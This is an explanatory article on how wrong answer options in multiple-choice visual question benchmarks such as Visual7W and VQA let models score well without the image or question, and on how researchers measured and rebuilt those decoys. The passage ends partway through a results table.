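# Shortcut learning in multiple-choice visual question answering: how wrong answer options let models ignore the image or the question

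## Multiple-choice image questions and tests that withhold part of the input

Visual question answering is the task of answering an ordinary-language question about an image. Researchers use it to test vision-language models, AI systems that take images and text together as input. The test is often multiple-choice, meaning the model receives an image, a question and a list of options and must pick the correct one. Chao, Hu and Sha (2017), in *Being Negative but Constructively*, call the correct option the target and each wrong one a decoy. Many other papers call decoys "distractors."

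The choice of decoys, or wrong options, determines what a multiple-choice test measures. If the decoys are poor, a model can find the correct answer from the options alone, from the options and the question, or from the options and the image. Its score then rises for reasons that have little to do with understanding a picture. Researchers showed this in 2016 on Visual7W, an early benchmark of questions about photographs. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) reported that models scored above chance on six video question benchmarks without being given the video.

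In an invented example, a photograph of a railway platform shows a bicycle leaning against a bench, an umbrella lying on the seat, a suitcase standing near the tracks and a man playing a guitar. The question is "What is leaning against the bench?" and the options are (A) an umbrella, (B) a bicycle, (C) a guitar and (D) a suitcase. The correct answer is B. A model has to use the question and the photograph together to find it. The question alone does not rule out any option, because people lean all four objects against benches, and neither does a list of the objects in the photograph, because all four are there.

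### Why benchmarks offer options

Without the options, the same item is hard to grade. "A bike" and "the blue racer beside the man with the guitar" are both correct, while "a motorbike" is wrong, even though it looks closer to the expected answer than the longer description does. The *VQA* dataset (2015) collected ten human answers per question because "white", "tan" and "off-white" may all be correct for one object. It had an open-ended format and a multiple-choice format with 18 options.

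Grading by string comparison works badly for current models, which tend to answer in longer phrases than the grading rules allow for. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation*, tested GPT-4o on the open-ended dataset VQAv2. Its accuracy was 32% under the official rule and 88% after people corrected the rule's mistakes. A language model can grade the answers instead, but the score then depends on which model is the judge. In the same study, two versions of GPT-4o graded identical answers from 12 models. The newer version gave scores 6% higher, though both ranked the models in the same order. Piercy and colleagues had two judges rate the same free-text answers about videos and found differences of up to 14.7 points on a 100-point scale.

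A program can grade a multiple-choice answer by checking only which letter the model chose, but the options themselves give the model information. *DatBench* (DatologyAI, 2026) removed the four options from AI2D, a benchmark of school science diagrams, and required models to write their own answers. Average accuracy across the tested models fell from 77.56% to 40.53%. Some of that drop occurs because models can no longer guess the right option by chance, and some may come from strict grading. The rest comes from losing the information in the options.

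### Shortcuts, and the decoys that create them

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the general problem its name. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world use. Its best-known example is an image classifier that recognizes cows on grass but fails on a cow at the beach, because it relied on grass to predict "cow". The paper also describes a school exam that asks whether Hannibal had 19, 34 or 40 elephants, on which a pupil who memorized the chapter outscores one who understood it.

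Geirhos and colleagues distinguish the rule a model learns from the regularity in the data that makes the rule work, which they call a shortcut opportunity. Work on benchmarks usually calls the regularity itself the shortcut. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022), for example, defines shortcuts as statistical correlations in the data that let a model score highly without the intended knowledge. In a multiple-choice benchmark, many of these correlations come from the decoys, and changing the decoys of the railway item is enough to produce each of the main types.

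Suppose the writers replace the umbrella, the guitar and the suitcase with a sextant, a harpoon and a weather vane. "A bicycle" is often the target elsewhere in the benchmark, but the other three never are, because the writers use them only as decoys. A model trained on the benchmark's other items can learn which phrases tend to be right and choose the bicycle without the image or the question. This answer-only shortcut is why a model trained only on the answers reached 52.9% on Visual7W's four-option questions, as *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines* (2016) reported. Differences in style can also reveal the target. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave the language model LLaMA-2 70B only the four options of each item in HellaSwag, a text benchmark, and it picked the target 58.5% of the time. People had written HellaSwag's targets and a model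 had written its decoys, which probably left a difference in style.

For the question "What is leaning against the bench?", with the correct answer "bicycle", the decoys could be "yellow", "three" and "at noon". All three are common correct answers to other questions, so a model can't identify the answer from the options alone. Once it reads the question, though, it can choose "bicycle" without the image, because no other option is the right kind of answer. This is a question-only shortcut. Such decoys appear when designers draw wrong answers at random from a pool, as *VQA* did to fill its lists up to 18 options. A subtler version uses decoys that are the right kind of answer but unlikely, such as "piano", "cow" and "lighthouse". A model can rule these out using general knowledge about what people lean against benches.

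The image-only shortcut depends on decoys that fit the question but are missing from the picture, such as a ladder, a broom and a pair of skis. A system can then ignore the question, list the objects in the photograph, and find only one option that matches. Annotators can easily produce such decoys when they write them from the question without looking at the image, which *Visual Question Answering* (2016) describes as the procedure for Visual7W.

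The names "question-only" and "image-only" can mislead, because the model also sees the answer options in both tests. In the answer-only test, it sees the options alone. A giveaway in the options therefore raises all three scores, so a high question-only score does not by itself show that the question contributed anything. The answer-only score is needed for comparison.

Piercy and colleagues ran a different test, a "no question" condition that hid the options as well as the question and asked for a letter. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 24.4% on the four-option benchmark LVBench, against 25% for guessing. That result shows only that the model gained nothing from favoring particular letters. It doesn't show whether the video and the options together would have been enough to answer correctly.

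### The missing-input test

To find such shortcuts, testers use missing-input tests, in which they withhold the image, the question or both, keep the answer options, and score the model on what remains. Accuracy when only the image is withheld is called the blind score.

A well-known forerunner of these tests used text. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. For the large SNLI dataset, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

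The workers' habits explain much of this. They tended to use "nobody" or "never" in false sentences, and general words such as "animal" and "outdoors" in true ones. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks belonged to the "left open" class. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tried the approach on ten datasets, and on six of them it scored higher than always guessing the most common label.

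Crowd workers who write decoys are in much the same position as those who write false hypotheses, and replacing them with a machine does not obviously help. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar giveaways in inference data written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences also did better on other models' sentences than on human ones, which suggests that different models produce similar giveaways.

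These early tests all trained a model. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, give the recipe:

1. Decide which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training and test item down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training items.
4. Score it on the reduced test items.

Researchers now mostly run these tests by prompting an already trained model. *Video-Index* (2026), for example, gives Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 the text and options with the instruction "You will answer a question about a video WITHOUT seeing the video." Balepur and colleagues call this a partial-input prompt and present it as the counterpart of training a model on partial input.

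Training a model on partial inputs and prompting an existing model with them measure different things. A trained model learns whatever regularities the benchmark has, including ones found nowhere else, such as "two" often being the answer to counting questions. A prompted model relies on general knowledge, familiarity with how test answers look, and possibly memory of the test itself. It can also infer the missing input. Balepur and colleagues had LLaMA-2 guess the missing question from the options of a science exam and then answer its own guess. In 43 cases, it reached the target answer through a question that the options could answer, and in 42% of those the guessed question had the same meaning as the real one.

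Prompting a text-only model and training one can therefore give different results. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, tried both with a text-only Qwen2-7B on MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. When prompted, the model gave the correct answer an average probability of 24.2% on MMStar, which has four options, and 25.5% on VSI-Bench, so the two benchmarks looked equally free of text shortcuts. After training on part of each test set's text, it gained 5.4 points on the held-out items of MMStar and 13.6 on those of VSI-Bench. Prompting is still the more common test, partly because most current benchmarks have no training set, which rules out the standard method of training a text-only model on the training set and scoring it on the test set.

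Tests that remove either the question or the image cannot detect shortcuts that depend on both. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched the training questions of VQA v2, an open-ended dataset, for simple predictive rules and found about 1.12 million. Roughly 90% combined words in the question with objects in the image. For example, "what" and "sport" plus a visible racket predict "tennis". Researchers disagree about what a high or low score on tests that withhold part of the input proves. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that a high score shows that a cue exists, not that models use it.

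### Chance level, vision-blind gap and chance-corrected share

A blind score is hard to interpret without the chance level, which is the accuracy of uniform random guessing. For a question with *N* options, the chance level is 1/*N*, so 25% with four. For a benchmark that mixes formats, it is the average of 1/*N* over all items. If half the items are yes-or-no and half have four options, the chance level is (50% + 25%)/2 = 37.5%. Inverting the average number of options, three, would give 33.3%, which is too low.

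Small differences from chance are usually noise. *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026) reports a blind score of 23.8% for Qwen3-8B on 1,017 four-option questions. Random guessing on that many questions would average 25%, with a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the score is consistent with guessing.

A score far below chance more often points to faulty scoring. Piercy and colleagues tested Gemini 3.6 Flash on QBench-Video without the videos. The items have two to four options, and the chance level is 37.3%. The benchmark's scoring program gave a score of 17.3%, but it accepted only a bare letter, and 562 of the 868 answers had the letter in parentheses. A program that accepted more formats scored the same answers at 50.8%.

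Repeated attempts also make a lucky correct answer more likely. *DatBench* gives the probability that at least one of *M* random guessers answers an item with *N* options correctly as 1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*M*, which is 76% for four options and five guessers. Deleting every item that any blind model has answered correctly will therefore remove many that were answered only by luck.

Let *F* be a model's accuracy on the full input, *B* its blind score and *C* the chance level. The vision-blind gap is *F* − *B*, in percentage points. The chance-corrected share, the part of the above-chance accuracy that survives without the image, is

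(*B* − *C*) / (*F* − *C*).

The formula follows from a simple model of guessing. Suppose a system solves a fraction *k* of the items and guesses on the others. Its accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)*C*, so *k* = (accuracy − *C*)/(1 − *C*). Dividing the blind *k* by the full-input *k* cancels the 1 − *C* and gives the share. The model is crude, since a system that can rule out two of four options is neither solving the item nor guessing at random, but it is good enough to show the size of the effect. On AI2D, for instance, 77.56% accuracy with four options corresponds to a *k* of about 70%, so lucky guesses would explain about seven of the 37 points lost when the options were removed.

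The obvious alternative, the raw ratio *B*/*F*, is most misleading when there are few options. A model has the same two scores on each of the three invented benchmarks below.

| Options | Chance level | Full input | Blind | Vision-blind gap | Raw ratio | Chance-corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 62.5% | 0% |
| 4 | 25% | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 62.5% | 45.5% |
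| 10 | 10% | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 62.5% | 57.1% |

The gap and the raw ratio are identical in every row, but the blind model performs at chance on the two-option benchmark and keeps more than half of its above-chance accuracy on the ten-option one. Correcting for chance also changes real results. Piercy and colleagues tested Gemini 3.6 Flash on six video benchmarks with chance levels between 12.8% and 37.3%. On average, the model kept 51% of its accuracy without the video by the raw ratio and 29% after the correction.

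The corrected share becomes unstable when the full score is close to chance. With four options, a full score of 30% and a blind score of 28% give a share of 3/5, or 60%. If the blind score falls to 26%, the share falls to 20%. For a model that barely beats guessing, the gap in points and the number of items are safer to report.

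## How Visual7W could be answered without the image or the question

Visual7W is named after seven question words: what, where, when, who, why, how and which. Zhu, Groth and colleagues (2015) collected 327,939 question-answer pairs about 47,300 everyday photographs and gave every question four options, so random guessing would get 25% right. They wanted a benchmark with plenty of room for progress, and at first it seemed to be one, since people answered 96.6% of the questions correctly and the best model 55.6%.

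### Who wrote the wrong options

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the questions and correct answers while looking at the photographs. Three other workers judged each question-answer pair, and Zhu and colleagues kept the 85.8% that at least two of the three called good. Zhu and colleagues also left out yes-or-no questions, partly because such questions inflate the scores of simple baselines.

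For "which" questions, the answer is a region of the image, such as one pillow among several. Workers who could see the image made the decoys by drawing three boxes around other objects in it. The other six question words account for 139,868 questions with written answers. For these, workers saw the question and the correct answer but not the image, and wrote three plausible wrong answers. They needed the correct answer to avoid writing another correct one. Zhu and colleagues preferred human writers because automatic methods tended to produce paraphrases of the correct answer.

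The decoys look sensible when each question is considered alone. One question asked when a picture was taken. The correct answer was "During a wedding", and the decoys included a bar mitzvah and a funeral, which also fit the question. But the writers could not know what else was in the photograph, and the procedure did not track how often a phrase had been a correct answer or a decoy elsewhere in the dataset.

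In Zhu and colleagues' own tests without images, five workers answered each written-answer question from the question and options alone. Their majority vote was correct 35.3% of the time overall and 43.9% of the time on "why" questions. An LSTM, a type of neural network that reads text word by word, scored 46.2% with its image features set to zero. Zhu and colleagues attributed the network's lead over people to its having learned in training which answers were common. They did not run a test with only the options. Their LSTM was also trained only on correct answers, so it had no chance to learn what decoys look like.

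The Visual7W results contain an early sign of the problem. With the image but no question, the LSTM scored 29.9% on the "which" questions and between 42.2% and 66.0% on the other six types. This is consistent with the fact that the people who made the wrong options could see the photograph for "which" questions but not for the others. It is weak evidence, though, because the options for "which" questions are boxes, and the lack of wording whose frequency a model could learn could also explain the lower score.

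### A network that scores one option at a time

In 2016 most systems chose an answer from a fixed list, often the 5,000 most common answers in the training data. Allan Jabri, Armand Joulin and Laurens van der Maaten of Facebook AI Research tried something simpler in *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines*. Their network takes an image, a question and one answer option, and estimates whether the three belong together. It scores each of the four options separately and picks the one with the highest score.

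The input is a list of 2,648 numbers. Of these, 2,048 describe the image and come from ResNet-101, a network already trained to recognize objects. Another 300 describe the question and the last 300 describe the option. Both text descriptions are averages of word vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways. If **x** is the whole list, the score is

*y* = σ(**W**₂ max(0, **W**₁**x**) + *b*)

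where training sets the matrices **W**₁ and **W**₂ and the constant *b*, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The step in the middle is the network's one hidden layer, with 8,192 units. For every correct combination, the training also included two of the same question's decoys as examples of wrong ones. This network therefore did learn what decoys look like.

On the 42,031 test questions with written answers, the network scored 67.1%, and the best earlier system in the comparison scored 62.2%. Jabri and colleagues then trained versions of the network with less input. The version given the image and options but not the question scored 63.8%, still higher than the earlier system, which had all three inputs. With only the question and options, the network scored 58.5%, and with only the options it scored 52.9%.

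The answer-only model scores each option separately, using 300 numbers that represent the phrase, and never compares the four options with each other. It therefore cannot use the fact that one option is longer than the rest or is the odd one out. Its entire gain over the 25% chance level must come from some phrases being more likely than others to be correct, regardless of the other options.

Jabri and colleagues also tested a linear version of their model, without the hidden layer, that took the image, the question and the option as inputs. It scores each option by adding one contribution from each input. The image and question contributions are the same for all four options, so they cannot affect which option wins. The linear model is in effect an answer-only model, and it scored 44.7%.

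The size of the shortcut varied with the question word. The answer-only network scored 74.3% on "when" questions, where the full network reached 82.1%. On "what" questions the two scores were 47.3% and 64.5%, so the other inputs contributed much more there. Jabri and colleagues also compared the full network with the question-only one on particular skills:

| Questions about | Approximate number in the test set | Question and options | All inputs |
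|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 5,000 | 55% | 56% |
| Causes ("why") | 2,600 | 64% | 68% |
| Colors | 5,000 | 52% | 57% |
| Relative position | 1,500 | 50% | 55% |
| Actions | 1,200 | 63% | 77% |

Counting objects requires seeing them, yet adding the image raised accuracy on counting questions by only one point. The image helped more on questions about actions, where the image and options without the question were already enough for 75% accuracy. Jabri and colleagues concluded that the systems of the time were not significantly better than ones designed to exploit dataset biases. They suspected that the leading models might be the ones that "cheat" the best.

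They also trained the network on the *VQA* dataset and tested it on Visual7W without further training. Both datasets take their photographs from the same source, so a general ability to match phrases to pictures should have carried over. The image-only score fell from 63.8% to 29.4%, barely above chance, while the full network's score fell from 67.1% to 53.8%. Much of what the image-only network had learned evidently applied only to Visual7W. The drop probably exaggerates this somewhat, because most of *VQA*'s decoys are random or very common answers, and a network trained on them may have learned patterns that lowered its score on Visual7W.

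### The same tests on machines and people

Chao and colleagues repeated these experiments with the same kind of network, using image features from a deeper version of ResNet, and gave people the same tests. Three Mechanical Turk workers answered each of 1,000 randomly sampled questions, and no worker saw the same question under two conditions. All scores are for questions with four options, so chance is 25%.

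| Input | Trained network | People |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | 52.9% | not tested |
| Question and options | 58.2% | 36.4% |
| Image and options | 62.4% | 75.3% |
| Image, question and options | 65.7% | 88.4% |

Chao and colleagues did not test people on the answer options alone, but assumed they would find all four equally likely. That is plausible for someone who has not studied the dataset, although a careful reader might do slightly better than chance by spotting an odd phrase.

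Given only the answer options, the network scored 52.9%, which is 69% of its above-chance accuracy with all inputs ((52.9 − 25)/(65.7 − 25)). Adding the question raised its score by only 5.3 points, to 58.2%.

The workers and the network differ most when the image is missing. The workers scored 36.4%, and the network scored 21.8 points higher. The network is unlikely to have had more general knowledge, but it had trained on 69,817 questions whose decoys came from the same process as those in the test. The workers had only general knowledge to go on, so their score is a fair estimate of how far common sense gets someone on these questions. The 21.8-point gap measures what there was to learn about this particular dataset.

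The image-only row shows a different flaw, and here the human score is more informative than the network's. People who saw the image but not the question still picked the correct answer 75.3% of the time. Chao and colleagues attribute this to the image-only shortcut, since many decoys suit the question but are missing from the photograph. They also take the network's 62.4% as a sign that detecting objects is often enough. That interpretation is less secure, because the network scored 52.9% from the answer options alone. The workers had no such advantage, so their score must come mostly from the picture.

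Adding the question to the image and options raised the human score by 13.1 points and the network's by 3.3. Chao and colleagues attribute the network's smaller gain to the model's weak language component. The decoys also mattered, because a network that can answer most training questions without using their text gains little from learning to use it.

Chao and colleagues measured human accuracy at 88.4% with all inputs, well below the 96.6% that Zhu and colleagues reported. The difference in scoring methods is enough to explain the gap. Zhu and colleagues scored the majority vote of five workers, while Chao and colleagues averaged the workers' individual accuracy. If each of five workers were right 88.4% of the time and their mistakes were independent, at least three of them would be right on 98.7% of the questions.

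### Correct answers that rarely appeared as decoys

Chao and colleagues found a difference between the correct answers and the decoys by counting how often each correct answer appeared in either role. The 69,817 training questions have 19,503 distinct correct answers, so each is the correct answer to about 3.6 questions on average. The same questions have about 210,000 decoys. If the decoys came only from the list of correct answers, each answer would appear as a decoy 210,000/19,503 ≈ 10.7 times on average, or three times as often as it appears as the correct answer. Each actually appeared as a decoy 7.2 times on average.

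The shortfall of 3.5 appearances per answer across 19,503 answers amounts to roughly 69,000 decoys, a third of the total or about one per question. These decoys were never the correct answer to any question in the training set, probably because the two groups of writers drew on different sources. Correct answers describe what people photograph, and the same few things recur. Someone inventing a wrong answer to go with "During a wedding" isn't limited to what people photograph and may well think of a bar mitzvah.

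A model that has seen the training set can use this with no understanding of language at all. Chao and colleagues wrote the simplest version down as a rule for the probability that an option *C* is correct:

*P*(correct | *C*) = *T* / (*T* + *D*/*K*)

Here *T* is the number of times *C* was a target in the training set, *D* is the number of times it was a decoy, and *K* is the number of decoys per question, which is three for Visual7W. Dividing by *K* accounts for there being three decoys to every target, so a phrase that appears as a decoy three times as often as it appears as a target scores 0.5. A phrase that never occurred in training also gets 0.5.

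With the averages for Visual7W, a typical target scores

3.6 / (3.6 + 7.2/3) = 3.6/6.0 = 0.6.

With the expected 10.7 decoy appearances it would have scored 0.5, and the rule would have had nothing to work with. A phrase that was only ever a decoy scores 0, and one that was only ever a target scores 1. Invented counts for four options to the question "What is leaning against the bench?" show how the rule chooses:

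| Option | Times a target | Times a decoy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a bicycle | 40 | 60 | 40/(40 + 20) = 0.67 |
| a weather vane | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| an umbrella | 20 | 90 | 20/(20 + 30) = 0.4 |
| a sextant | 0 | 4 | 0/(0 + 1.33) = 0 |

A rule that scores each option from a table of counts and picks the highest was correct on 48.73% of the test set, against 25% for guessing and 52.9% for the answer-only network. The rule therefore achieves 85% of the network's gain over chance. The network's extra four points may come from its word vectors. Visual7W has "During the daytime.", "During daytime." and "In the daytime." as separate answers. Their vectors are almost the same, so what the network learns about one carries over to the others, while the rule has to count each phrase separately.

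Similar scores do not prove that the network was using frequency, since the network and the rule could have been right on different questions. Chao and colleagues found better evidence by changing the frequencies. They added six more decoys to each question, which made ten options and a chance level of 10%, and drew them from the dataset's correct answers in two ways. In the first, every distinct answer was equally likely to be drawn. An answer that had been correct hundreds of times was then added as a decoy no more often than one that had been correct once, so common answers still stood out, and the answer-only network scored 39.6%. In the second, they drew answers in proportion to how often each had been correct, and the network's score fell to 11.6%, close to guessing.

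Balancing the frequencies did not fix the benchmark as a whole. With the same proportional decoys, the network scored 50.3% from the question and options alone, because most answers drawn at random from other questions do not fit the question being asked. Adding the image raised the score to 60.2%. Chao and colleagues then proposed three design rules for decoys, including balanced frequency, which they called neutrality, and used all three to rebuild Visual7W's decoys.

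### An options-only check in 2026

Some recent evaluations include the answer-only test as a routine control. *Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how models that take text, images and sound cope when one of these inputs is damaged. Kang and colleagues tested 14 models, including several versions of Gemini and Qwen, on 273 questions from three existing benchmarks. If the models could find the answers in the options, the effect of a damaged image or soundtrack would be hard to interpret, so the researchers also gave them only the four options for each question. Average accuracy was 29.96%, 4.96 points above chance.

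Kang and colleagues also checked whether the order of the options mattered by presenting each question in four orders, so that every option occupied every position once. With undamaged inputs, accuracy averaged 73.16% across the orders and was 70.86% in the worst one. The effects of wording and order were both smaller than the main losses from damaged inputs, the largest of which averaged more than 11 points. The researchers therefore conclude that neither the wording of the options nor their position accounts for the findings.

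The check is adequate for that purpose. A single model guessing on 273 four-option questions would have a standard error of about 2.6 points. Averaging over 14 models reduces this error less than averaging over 14 independent samples would, because all the models answered the same questions. The excess of 4.96 points may be real, but it is small. Adding the question raises accuracy only a little. Models given the question and options scored 32.5% on average, ranging from 28.0% (OLA-7B) to 38.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash).

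The figure is not directly comparable with Visual7W's 52.9%, because Jabri and colleagues trained their network on Visual7W's own questions, while Kang and colleagues only prompted existing models. A prompted model, like Chao and colleagues' workers, has not learned patterns in the benchmark's decoys, so its answer-only score could have been close to chance on Visual7W too, despite the unbalanced decoy frequencies. *Modality Fault Lines* has only 273 questions, too few to train a network for a direct comparison.

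Other benchmarks report only the question-only test. *EGOSTREAM* (2026), which tests memory for events in first-person video, gives a text-only score as a sanity check in an appendix. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters received the question and four options without the video and scored 25.42%, about what guessing would give. Because the model saw the options, this result also makes it unlikely that it could have gained much from the options alone. However, the score is an average over seven question categories, and the model reached 34.63% on the one about social interaction. Visual7W's answer-only scores also differed by question type, with 47.3% on "what" questions and 74.3% on "when" questions.

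## Rebuilding the wrong answers of Visual7W and VQA

Chao and colleagues wanted answer options on which a model would do badly if it ignored either the image or the question, so they set three rules for the decoys. Neutrality means that a phrase is the target about as often as you would expect from how often it appears as a decoy, so counting phrases doesn't help a model choose. A decoy is "question only unresolvable" if it answers the question as plausibly as the target does, so a model needs the image to reject it. A decoy is "image only unresolvable" if it suits the picture, either because it names something visible or because it correctly answers another question about the same picture, so a model needs the question to reject it.

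Neutrality is the easiest of these to achieve, because designers can use the dataset's own correct answers as decoys. The rules about the question and the image conflict. Chao and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a train with the question "What vehicle is pictured?" A bus fits the question but is not in the photograph, and a platform may be in the photograph but is not a vehicle. A decoy that fitted both would be a vehicle in the photograph, and so a correct answer.

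Some decoys satisfy both rules. In the railway example at the start, the umbrella, guitar and suitcase do, because the question identifies one of several visible objects by its position. But a program can find such decoys only if it already has a record of which objects are where in the picture, and many questions have none of this kind. Chao and colleagues therefore mixed decoys that fit the question with decoys that fit the image in each list, and drew both kinds from correct answers to other questions to keep them neutral.

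### Where the new decoys come from

The procedure needs only images, questions and correct answers, so it also works on datasets that never had decoys. For each question it runs as follows:

1. Average the word vectors of every question in the dataset and rank the other questions by how closely their averages point in the same direction (cosine similarity). Keep the closest ones, for example 10,000, and go down the list collecting their correct answers. These are the similar-question decoys.
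2. Collect the correct answers to the other questions about the same image, in random order. These are the same-image decoys.
3. Drop any candidate that contains the target or sits inside it, such as "daytime" when the target is "during the daytime".
4. Drop any candidate that is too close in meaning to the target or to a decoy already on the list.
5. Stop at three decoys of each kind, which makes seven options with the target.

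When fewer than three candidates remained, Chao and colleagues picked the missing ones at random from the dataset's original decoys. For datasets without original decoys, they picked from the ten most common correct answers.

The check on meaning uses WordNet, a database that arranges English word senses in a hierarchy from general to specific. The Wu-Palmer score of two senses is

2*d*ₛ / (*d*₁ + *d*₂)

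where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their depths in the hierarchy and *d*ₛ is the depth of their nearest shared ancestor. Two senses at depth 10 with a shared ancestor at depth 9 score 18/20 = 0.9, and the procedure accepts only candidates that score below 0.9.

To compare two phrases, the program finds each word's best match in the other phrase and multiplies the match scores. It does this in both directions and keeps the higher result. For "cat" and "a cute cat", the score starting from "cat" is 1 because its only word has a perfect match. The score starting from "a cute cat" is low because "cute" has no good match. Keeping the higher score correctly removes "a cute cat" from the decoys for "cat".

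Same-image decoys are neutral almost automatically. Suppose an image has five questions, about the average in Visual7W's training set. Each correct answer is then a candidate decoy for the other four questions. Each of those questions uses three of its four candidates, so on average an answer appears as a decoy 4 × 3/4 = 3 times and as a target once. This is the ratio needed for neutrality when each question has three decoys. Several earlier datasets took decoys from similar questions or captions, but according to Chao and colleagues, none took them from the same image.

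### Each repair alone opens another shortcut

Chao and colleagues trained the same simple network as before on each new version of Visual7W, once for every combination of inputs. They always tested it on the same kind of decoys it had trained on. All scores are percentages.

| Input | Original decoys | Same-image decoys | Similar-question decoys | Both new kinds | Both new kinds and original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
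| Number of options | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Chance level | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 14.3 | 10.0 |
| Options only | 52.9 | 27.0 | 34.1 | 17.7 | 15.6 |
| Image and options | 62.4 | 27.3 | 55.0 | 23.6 | 22.2 |
| Question and options | 58.2 | 84.1 | 40.7 | 37.8 | 31.9 |
| Image, question and options | 65.7 | 84.1 | 57.6 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| People, all inputs | 88.4 | not tested | not tested | 84.1 | not tested |

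With only same-image decoys, the network scored 27.3% from the image and options, almost the same as from the options alone. But it scored 84.1% from the question and options, and adding the image did not raise that score. The question helps this much because the four options answer four different questions, so most decoys are the wrong kind of answer, as "yellow" and "at noon" were for the bicycle. A dataset with these decoys would look much easier than the original while testing vision less.

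The similar-question decoys had the opposite effect. Given the image and options, the network scored 55.0%, and adding the question raised that by only 2.6 points. Because the decoys come from questions about other images, most of them name things that are not in the image being asked about. This brings back the image-only shortcut.

Combining the two kinds of decoys removed most of both shortcuts. Adding the question to the image and options now raised accuracy by 28.4 points, compared with 3.3 with the original decoys. Adding the image to the question and options raised it by 14.2 points, compared with 7.5. The options alone gave 17.7% accuracy, close to the chance level of 14.3%. Adding the three original decoys lowered the full network's accuracy further, from 52.0% to 45.1%, so the human-written decoys still made the task harder.

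### Why 37.8% is too high

The question-only score should be judged against 25%, not the chance level of 14.3%. A solver that sees only the question can rule out the three same-image decoys, since they answer other questions. That leaves the target and three similar-question decoys, and if all four are equally plausible, the solver has to guess. A solver that sees only the image can likewise rule out the three similar-question decoys, which leaves it guessing among the target and three same-image ones. With perfect decoys, then, neither solver could do better than 25%.

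The image-only score of 23.6% is within the 25% limit. The question-only score of 37.8% is 12.8 points above it, so the question-only network must have found some of the similar-question decoys less plausible than the target. This fits its score of 40.7% when those three were the only decoys. Adding three more decoys lowered its score by only 2.9 points, presumably because it could already rule most of them out. The full network scored 27 points above 25%, so the question-only network kept 47% of that margin.

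One likely cause is that some answers are too common for neutrality to be possible. Suppose "in the daytime" is the correct answer to 60 of every 100 questions about when a picture was taken. With three decoys per question, neutrality would require it to appear as a decoy 180 times, but it can appear only once in each of the other 40 questions. In general, an answer that is correct for a share *p* of a group of similar questions can be a decoy in at most 1 − *p* of them. Neutrality requires 3*p*, so *p* can be no more than one quarter. If an answer is more common than that, a network that has learned the group's most common answer will beat guessing.

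Another cause is that a decoy taken from a similar question may be implausible for the new one. "What color is the banana?" is worded much like "What color is the car?", but nobody would answer "silver" to the question about the banana. A model with more general knowledge can reject more such decoys, so a current language model might well score above 37.8% on the same lists without any training on them.

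*SUREON* (Perez, Rau and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how well a model can do without the image when wrong options are borrowed from other questions. It contains questions about surgical videos, and its wrong options came from several sources, including correct answers to other questions of the same type. Given the questions and options without the video, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 55.6% with four options and 46.3% with seven, far above the chance levels of 25% and 14.3%. After training on the text of such items, it scored 69.9% and 62.3%. This way of borrowing answers is cruder than Chao and colleagues' search for similar questions, so the scores do not show how well a model could do on the rebuilt Visual7W without the images.

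Perez and colleagues' comparison with machine-written decoys is more informative. The untrained Qwen model scored 40.1% on four-option questions whose decoys three language models had written in the style of real answers, but training on the text raised its score to 78.9%. Borrowed answers were easier to reject by general knowledge and harder to learn from, as neutrality would predict, because they have no separate writer whose habits a model could pick up.

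Chao and colleagues tested people on the rebuilt questions only with all inputs shown. Unlike for the original Visual7W, there is no human score with some inputs hidden, so we can't separate common sense from learned patterns in the 37.8%.

### A weaker effect on VQA

In *VQA*, by contrast, three of the 17 decoys per question were generally plausible answers that people had written, four were random answers and ten came from the most common answers. These different methods make the two datasets' decoys easy to tell apart. Chao, Hu and Sha (2018), in *Cross-Dataset Adaptation for Visual Question Answering*, trained a classifier to tell whether an item came from *VQA* or Visual7W, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was 52.3% with the image alone, 76.3% with the question alone and 74.7% with the correct answer alone. With the decoys alone it was 95.8%, even though the classifier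 saw only three of them per item, as an average of their word vectors.

Chao and colleagues applied the repair to *VQA* and to Visual Genome, which had 1,445,322 question-answer pairs about 101,174 images but no decoys. They called the multiple-choice version of Visual Genome qaVG. *VQA* gives an answer full credit if at least three of the ten people who answered the question gave the same one, and partial credit for fewer matches, so a model's score is not quite the share of questions for which it picked the target.

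| Input | VQA, original | VQA, rebuilt | VQA without yes/no, original | VQA without yes/no, rebuilt | qaVG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 18 | 7 | 18 | 7 | 7 |
| Chance level | 5.6 | 14.3 | 5.6 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Options only | 31.2 | 31.2 | 28.8 | 23.6 | 19.5 |
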